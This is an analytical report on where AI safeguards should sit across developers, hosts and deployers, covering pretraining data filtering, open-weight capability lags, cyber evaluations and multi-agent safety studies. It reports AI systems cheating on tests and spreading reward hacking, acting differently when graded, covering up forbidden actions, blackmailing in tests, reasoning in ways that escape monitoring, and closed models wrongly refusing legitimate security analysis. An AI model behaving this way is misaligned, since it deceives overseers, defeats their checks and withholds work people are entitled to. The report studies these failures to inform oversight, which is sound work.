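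The effects of bad training are hard to predict too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it started giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, including faulty ones that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A deployer could easily miss this fault until a task happened to look like a test.

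Safety training has not prevented serious misbehaviour outside the laboratory. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's interpretability team now puts more effort into tracing the causes of such behaviour and anticipating how training will shape future models. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work, which limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

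Training can thus carry over to new settings, sometimes impressively, but the developer can't yet predict where it will stop working. This weakens the claim that one fix reaches every product. A hospital that connects a model to its prescription system is, knowingly or not, testing the developer's training in a new setting.

### After someone changes the weights

Safety built in during training is harder to preserve once a model's weights are published. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist manipulative prompts.

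The underlying difficulty is that teaching a model to refuse usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a filter with two stages:

1. A simple search looks for terms common in texts on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents pass this way.
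2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The filter removes documents that score above a set threshold.

The second stage exists because a keyword search also catches harmless biology. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. In the main experiments, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the training they dropped everything the keyword search caught, and they used the second stage only for the final phase of one version.

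They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on all of the text. They tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so they had to clean up the test first. On a version that hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to harm their general knowledge.

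To test whether the filtered models' ignorance would last, researchers trained them further on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still knew substantially less about the subject than the unfiltered model, and they resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining.

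Filtering also kept working after harmless changes to a model, which may matter more to ordinary companies. When the researchers trained the models on general encyclopaedia text, the filtered ones gained no hazardous knowledge. The main rival method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working after the same training. Williams and colleagues worried about integrators who damage a developer's safeguards without knowing it. Filtering avoids this problem because a company can't accidentally switch off a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge.

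### What filtering can't do

The team's attempts to undo the filtering ran for ten thousand steps, which used roughly 1/1,800th as much text as the 550 billion tokens the models had originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do that much could cheaply continue for longer. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material, since the relatively harmless collection they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000, which might deter a lone criminal but not a government.

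Filtering also does little if someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and placed a passage containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models answered well. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what its developer left out. But if the information is that easy to find online, the user could have found it without the model, which limits how much harm the model adds. Circuit breaking did help when the information was supplied, so the two methods are partly complementary, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

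Filtering also doesn't seem to work on behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can filter out detailed scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to obey harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If that is right, filtering could make a model ignorant of virology but couldn't stop an agent from blackmailing someone. Hacking may fall in between, because much of the knowledge it requires is also ordinary programming knowledge.

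The biggest uncertainty is whether the results hold for larger models. The models tested were small and weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions test far less than making a weapon requires. A frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the biology it does know. Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders could reasonably press them for these details.

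A newer idea might avoid some of the harm to legitimate science. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 project described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers confined hazardous knowledge to separate modules inside a model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so one model could serve both a vetted virologist and the general public. In principle, a developer could also publish the weights without the hazardous modules, but this would protect people only if the knowledge had stayed inside them.

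### What a developer keeps by hosting

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the safeguards in a model's weights are separate from those that run on a host's servers. To measure the full abilities of several American models, CAISI tested versions with the host's safeguards turned off. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that the model's safeguards might perform differently on Z.ai's service. A bank choosing a model should therefore test the service it will use, since the same weights can have different safeguards on another service.

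By keeping the weights on its own servers or those of a trusted host, a developer keeps several options:

- Filters. The developer can improve a filter without retraining the model, and customers can't train it away. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to stop many attacks but not all.
- Choice of customers. The developer can ban an account, or refuse a whole group of customers in advance. Amodei, defending Anthropic's record in an exchange covered in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, cited the company's very strict biology filters and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, often a critic, agreed that the measures on Amodei's list had cost Anthropic a good deal.
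- Different access for different people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a host could connect a filtered model to a library of hazardous research for trusted users only. This turns the main weakness of filtering into an advantage, as long as the host controls what goes into the prompt.
- Updates and withdrawal. When Anthropic learned that its Claude 4 models would blackmail people in tests, it could improve later models and retire the old ones.

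A host also learns things from real use that it can't learn from tests. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every situation the model might meet, so it also studies behaviour in training and real use. Models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company's researchers, since one would expect such models to behave best when being checked. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would misbehave. If most people run a model privately, its developer has far less real use to learn from.

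However, monitoring a hosted model is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is responding with tools that inspect a model's internal activity. A hospital that only sends requests to a hosted model can't use these tools, so if they become necessary, whoever runs the model will have to do more of the monitoring.

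### Which safeguards travel with the weights

| Measure | Does it go with published weights? | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining | Yes | Withstood a good deal of later training in small models; fails if someone supplies the information |
| Training the model to refuse, or circuit breaking | Yes, at first | People who run the model can undo it, and harmless retraining can weaken it |
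| Teaching values and the reasons for them | Yes, at first | Sometimes carries over to new settings; little evidence on how it survives deliberate changes |
| Filters on requests and answers | No | Lasts as long as the host maintains it |
| Monitoring and account bans | No | Lasts as long as the host maintains it; a banned user can go elsewhere |
| Updates and withdrawal | No | Reaches everyone on a hosted service, but not existing private copies |

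The best request to make of a developer therefore depends heavily on whether it will publish the weights. If it will, the most useful request is probably to filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, and the request has to come before training starts. Refusal training is still worth having for honest users, but it offers little protection against a determined criminal. If the developer hosts its models instead, persuading it to improve its filters or watch accounts more closely can reduce misuse immediately, even for models it has already trained.

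Accidents require different safeguards, because a bank's agent can mislead a customer without hazardous knowledge or tampering. Better values training by the developer might prevent some of these failures in every product at once, so it is worth pursuing. But even Anthropic can't predict where that training will hold, so the bank still has to test the agent on the bank's own tasks and limit what the agent can do.

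## How far open-weight models trail, and what the delay is worth

A hosted model's filters and account bans keep a dangerous capability from criminals only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same thing. After that, criminals can use the open model, and better filters at OpenAI or Anthropic no longer help much with that capability. The value of hosted safeguards against misuse therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use that time.

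### Estimates of the gap

Evaluators usually take an open-weight model, look for the closed model with the most similar scores, and count the months between them.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

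CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026. It used a method from exam design that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), or 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, close to GPT-5 from eight months earlier, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

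The fullest comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

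The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar figure from Lyptus Research, which rated 291 hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

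| Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall ability, best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall and on hacking | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, open models in general | 5.7 months |
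| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ widely even for a single model, DeepSeek V4. It matched American models about two months older in DeepSeek's own results, one five months older on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, and one eight months older on CAISI's broader set of tasks.

How far open-weight models appear to trail depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it published two hacking scores, which Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code. But it scored only 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

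It also matters whether developers could have seen the questions, because a model can do well on a public test if its developer trained it on those questions or very similar ones. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. Secrecy may not fully explain the wider gap on the private test, though, since DeepSeek V4 was also well behind on a public set of hacking challenges.

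Then there is the date from which the evaluator counts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a hacking score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those models were six or seven months old in October, when Epoch AI made the comparison. But Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, when they were only about four or five months old. Counted from launch, Epoch AI's estimate falls within UK AISI's range. (Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.)

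Most of these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. CAISI covered only public models in its May estimate but included the restricted Mythos Preview in July. Epoch AI's data listed one unreleased Google system without a score. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, so the delay before an open model matches it is four months longer if counted from February. Counting from June shows how long the public had access to the hosted version first, while counting from February better reflects how far ahead Anthropic was.

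A reasonable summary for 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, with longer delays more likely on unfamiliar or many-step work. When Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which is consistent with this pattern.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger difference in ability than it used to. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. A model six months ahead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long at the older rate (2^(6/8)) and about 2.4 times as long at the newer one.

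### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot claimed frontier-level performance, though still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so.

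The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found the model well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

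In the other test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it access to the network and told it to attack. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

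K3 succeeded only once, so it was much less reliable than the best closed models, which finished six or seven times out of ten. But average success rates can be misleading, because a criminal who can easily try again may need only one success.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The evaluators tested the American models without the host's safeguards, but ordinary customers can't switch those off. K3 may therefore be more useful to some criminals than a stronger model that refuses to help.

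The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. There was also little time to act on any findings, because the deadline for releasing the weights was 11 days after the hosted launch.

Z.ai took more time with GLM-5.3, giving security partners access first and publishing the weights last. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. Developers of open-weight models can therefore lengthen the delay too, so they are worth trying to persuade even when they are behind the frontier.

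### What the delay buys

Toner proposed in 2025 that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers" instead of relying on nonproliferation. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its wide spread. People can use that time to prepare for a capability they expect almost anyone to have later.

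Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that measures to control what AI can do, or who can use it, get harder to sustain as capabilities spread. They therefore urge more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. Adaptation can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or recover from it. They see it as a complement to controls on capability, so their argument isn't a case for abandoning safeguards at the leading developers.

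Suppose a new closed model can find a type of flaw in the software of 900 hospitals, and its filters stop criminals from using it to find the flaw. An open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later. The hospitals can fix 100 systems a month, so they need nine months to fix them all.

If they start at once, 300 hospitals are still vulnerable when the open model appears, and the last of them is safe three months later. One can measure the danger in hospital-months, where a hospital-month is one hospital being vulnerable for one month. With a delay of D months, the total is 50 × (9 − D)².

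| What happens | Vulnerable hospital-months |
|---|---|
| No delay | 4,050 |
| Six-month delay, hospitals start at once | 450 |
| Seven-month delay, hospitals start at once | 200 |
| Six-month delay, hospitals start three months before the closed model's release | 0 |
| Six-month delay, hospitals wait for the open model | 4,050 |

Even a delay too short for the hospitals to finish the job removes almost 90% of the danger here if they use it, but none if they wait. Starting early helps as much as a longer delay, and it doesn't depend on what a rival developer publishes. Anthropic offered something like this early start in April, when it gave Mythos to 12 partners and about 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before wider release.

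The example assumes that hospitals make steady progress and that the filters work completely until the open model appears. A delay may help much less against biological attacks. In Anthropic's contribution to the open-weight debate, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. If the hospitals needed three years instead of nine months, a six-month delay would remove only about 30% of the danger. For a vaccine, the reduction would probably be smaller still, because a vaccine protects nobody until it is finished.

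Even in computer security, fixing a flaw can create a new danger. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws, and a software company can start on that without help from the AI's developer.

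### What slows an open model down

Some open-weight models are too large for a criminal to run on a home computer. At one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 would need about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while a powerful home graphics card has around 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. For someone who will only use their own computer, the delay may therefore be several months longer than the estimates above.

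But most people can rent the hardware. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Those prices will not stop many criminals. Renting adds another company to the supply chain, but a company that only rents out the chips sees much less of what the customer does than one that hosts the model.

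The need for skill is a more lasting obstacle, at least for now. K3's simulated attack began with access to the network, but a criminal would have to get that access and avoid being noticed. Attackers need less skill as models do more by themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the Firefox attacks as autonomous, although they took place in a controlled test.

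The share of AI use that runs on open-weight models would show how much activity hosted safeguards already miss. Cloud companies and marketplaces can count only the use that passes through them, so their figures leave out use on private servers. Even a complete count could understate the risk, because people who plan to do harm have a particular reason to choose a model nobody monitors.

### The case for release

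Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July dozens of technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

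Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one, keep its data on its own servers and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The letter also makes a safety argument. It acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix more flaws in a model they can examine, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

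There is some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the defensive case is overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

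Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter's economic case. He thought barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted action against large-scale distillation, compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed, and tighter controls on chips for China, which might also widen the gap.

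Amodei disagreed mainly with the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted each model tested before release to find out which was true of it.

Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that become more attractive when models are free, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic's argument about China is about which government should have powerful AI, which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument.

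Amodei's position is more convincing on biology, where an attack might take weeks to prepare and a defence years. For computer security, the answer depends more on which defenders one means. Anthropic's early access to Mythos helped about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, without handing the model to criminals. An open release would also give the tool to a small hospital that had no early access, but ransomware gangs would get it the same day and would probably use it sooner. The hospital would gain more if the companies that write its software had the model first and sent it the fixes before anyone published the weights.

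## What deployers and integrators can see and change

The case for intervening downstream assumes that deployers and integrators affect risk, can see when something is going wrong, and have the means and motive to fix it. The first assumption is the easiest to support, because these companies decide what a model can do beyond producing text.

### What they add to a model

Neumann and Singh sort these additions by effect. Some give the model information or abilities, such as a company database or a web browser. Others change how it behaves, adapt it to a particular user, block certain requests or answers, or change how the answers look. Permissions matter as much as tools. The hospital agent, for example, can only draft an order for a doctor to sign.

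Additions can also make a model more capable. In 2023 research cited by Williams and colleagues, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that some additions improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They studied much weaker models than today's, and developers have since trained some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models themselves, so an integrator may now gain less from them.

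Newer gains come from combining agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. It also cites Jones and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can combine two models, each safe by itself, to complete harmful tasks that neither can do reliably alone. A developer that tests only its own model would miss this risk.

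Neumann and Singh point out that even the integrator that built an agent may not know in advance whose software will handle a request, because the agent may choose its tools and outside services while it works.

### Teams that are less careful than one agent

A team of agents can also be less safe than a single agent when nobody intends harm. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams using five Claude models, and every member of a team ran on the same model.

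In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Treating only 27 sepsis patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between missing that target and going over budget.

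In one version a single agent did all the work, and in the other a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. In a second task, the agents recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The popular articles were mostly false, so the agents had to trade accuracy against readership.

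The table gives the difference in percentage points between the team and the single agent. A negative number means the team did worse on safety.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

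Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a hospital can't predict how a team of agents will behave from a developer's tests of one agent, or even from its own tests of the same team on a different task.

To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Most agents kept to their own part of the program. When people do this, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each member of a group does less because someone else could act.

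On the sepsis task, controlling for those three behaviours shrank the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 percentage points to about 4. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the researchers' explanation, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. That could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

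Several sensible-sounding remedies didn't reliably help. These included a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and even telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Two other changes worked better:

- The manager put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file.
- The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

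Together, the safety lead and the document brought the teams' sepsis results back into the range of single agents. They also closed most of the gap on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Appointing a safety lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix it. The document had almost no effect on testing, but it seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious.

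A similar arrangement helped when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent did.

An integrator can make both changes by editing the agents' instructions, without changing the model's weights. But these changes only restore the judgement a single agent would have shown, and catching more sepsis cases costs more money. Someone at the hospital still has to decide how many missed patients are acceptable. The experiments covered only Claude models, so a company using another model would have to repeat them.

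### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a different failure, in which one agent's cheating encourages others to cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat by adding a line that returned the wrong answer.

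Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a file of their members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. An integrator could easily include such a sentence just to explain how the system works.

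Cheating became much more common once an agent could see that a teammate had got away with it:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |
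| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that timing matters a great deal, since a warning was far more effective when the system hadn't already approved the cheat. In a separate experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but 12 did so if they also saw one warning, and 2 if they saw two.

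The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. One likely reason is that they learned from the code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore reduce this carryover, and it takes little effort.

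Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, making sure warnings arrive before acceptance, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but nobody has tested that. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary companies.

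Choosing a different model worked at least as well as any of these fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may partly explain this, which would favour intervening with developers. But integrators can't reliably choose a model by its developer. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An integrator would do better to test candidate models in the team it plans to use.

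### How carefully people build

These studies show what downstream companies could do. Evidence about what they actually do is less encouraging, starting with a much simpler precaution.

Some model files can carry a hidden program that runs when someone loads the model. The common Pickle format allows this, but safer formats exist. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched other people's software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged for this or related dangers. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, in the code of 5,040 public GitHub projects.

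The most common model was a test model that rarely reaches real products, so the totals somewhat overstate the danger. The next most common was a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. It had been downloaded over 655,000 times and appeared in 449 projects and 82 online applications. People had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

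Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check on where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. For the most common types of software, they found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its known weakness. In 272 of these, the programmer used a loading function that offered no protection against hidden code in the file. In another 261, protection was available, but the programmer had switched it off or left the setting at its default.

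Not all of these places are vulnerable, because leaving out a setting is harmless if the default is safe. PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI libraries, adopted a safer default in 2025. The sample was also limited to public code, which includes student exercises as well as commercial software. Still, the public warnings had not stopped people from using these models.

Better defaults may reduce risk more than further warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that software built with many different libraries calls the same few functions to download and load models. The maintainers of those functions, who are neither frontier developers nor deployers, could protect thousands of projects at once by changing the defaults.

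Makers of AI agents also often disclose little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers could find no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries, eight for each agent. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

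Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hospital that bought an agent from any other company in the index would have found no such report.

Companies that sell tools for building business agents usually leave much of the protection to their customers. HubSpot's Breeze is typical. By default, its agents ask for approval before they act, but a customer can let them run without approval when an event such as a database change triggers them. HubSpot can't foresee every use of Breeze, and customers have no way to inspect the OpenAI models it runs on.

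Deployers may also struggle to see what their agents are doing. For 12 of the 30 agents, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Four agents had no documented way to stop them. A company using one of these agents would have to add the missing logs or off switch itself, if the product allowed it.

The companies may have protections they haven't disclosed. Only four sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections, and some will have published more since. But deployers can rely only on the protections they can find out about.

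The index also supports the argument that a fix or flaw in one developer's model reaches many products, since nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine agents let customers choose between different developers' models, which gives them some protection if one model gets worse.

### What users of open-weight models must supply

Companies that run open-weight models themselves take on more of this work. In a Capgemini survey reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. One reason is cost. The online bank Revolut said its coding costs fell by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

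A hosted model's safeguards sometimes hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, leading closed models refused to help analyse the attackers' code because they wrongly classified the request as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This was one reason Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model.

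*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance's main point is that whoever runs the model may have to supply the safety controls that a provider would otherwise handle. The guidance lists 30 types of risk, and its recommendations amount to four kinds of work.

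- Check the file first. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a model is identical to the one its developer published. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk.
- Test the model for the intended use. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without making it any worse at its job, so an ordinary performance test may not reveal the damage.
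- Put several controls around the model. These include filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use it and how often, and human oversight. A company can update them much faster than anyone can retrain the model.
- Keep watching after deployment for altered versions, new methods of misuse and newly discovered flaws.

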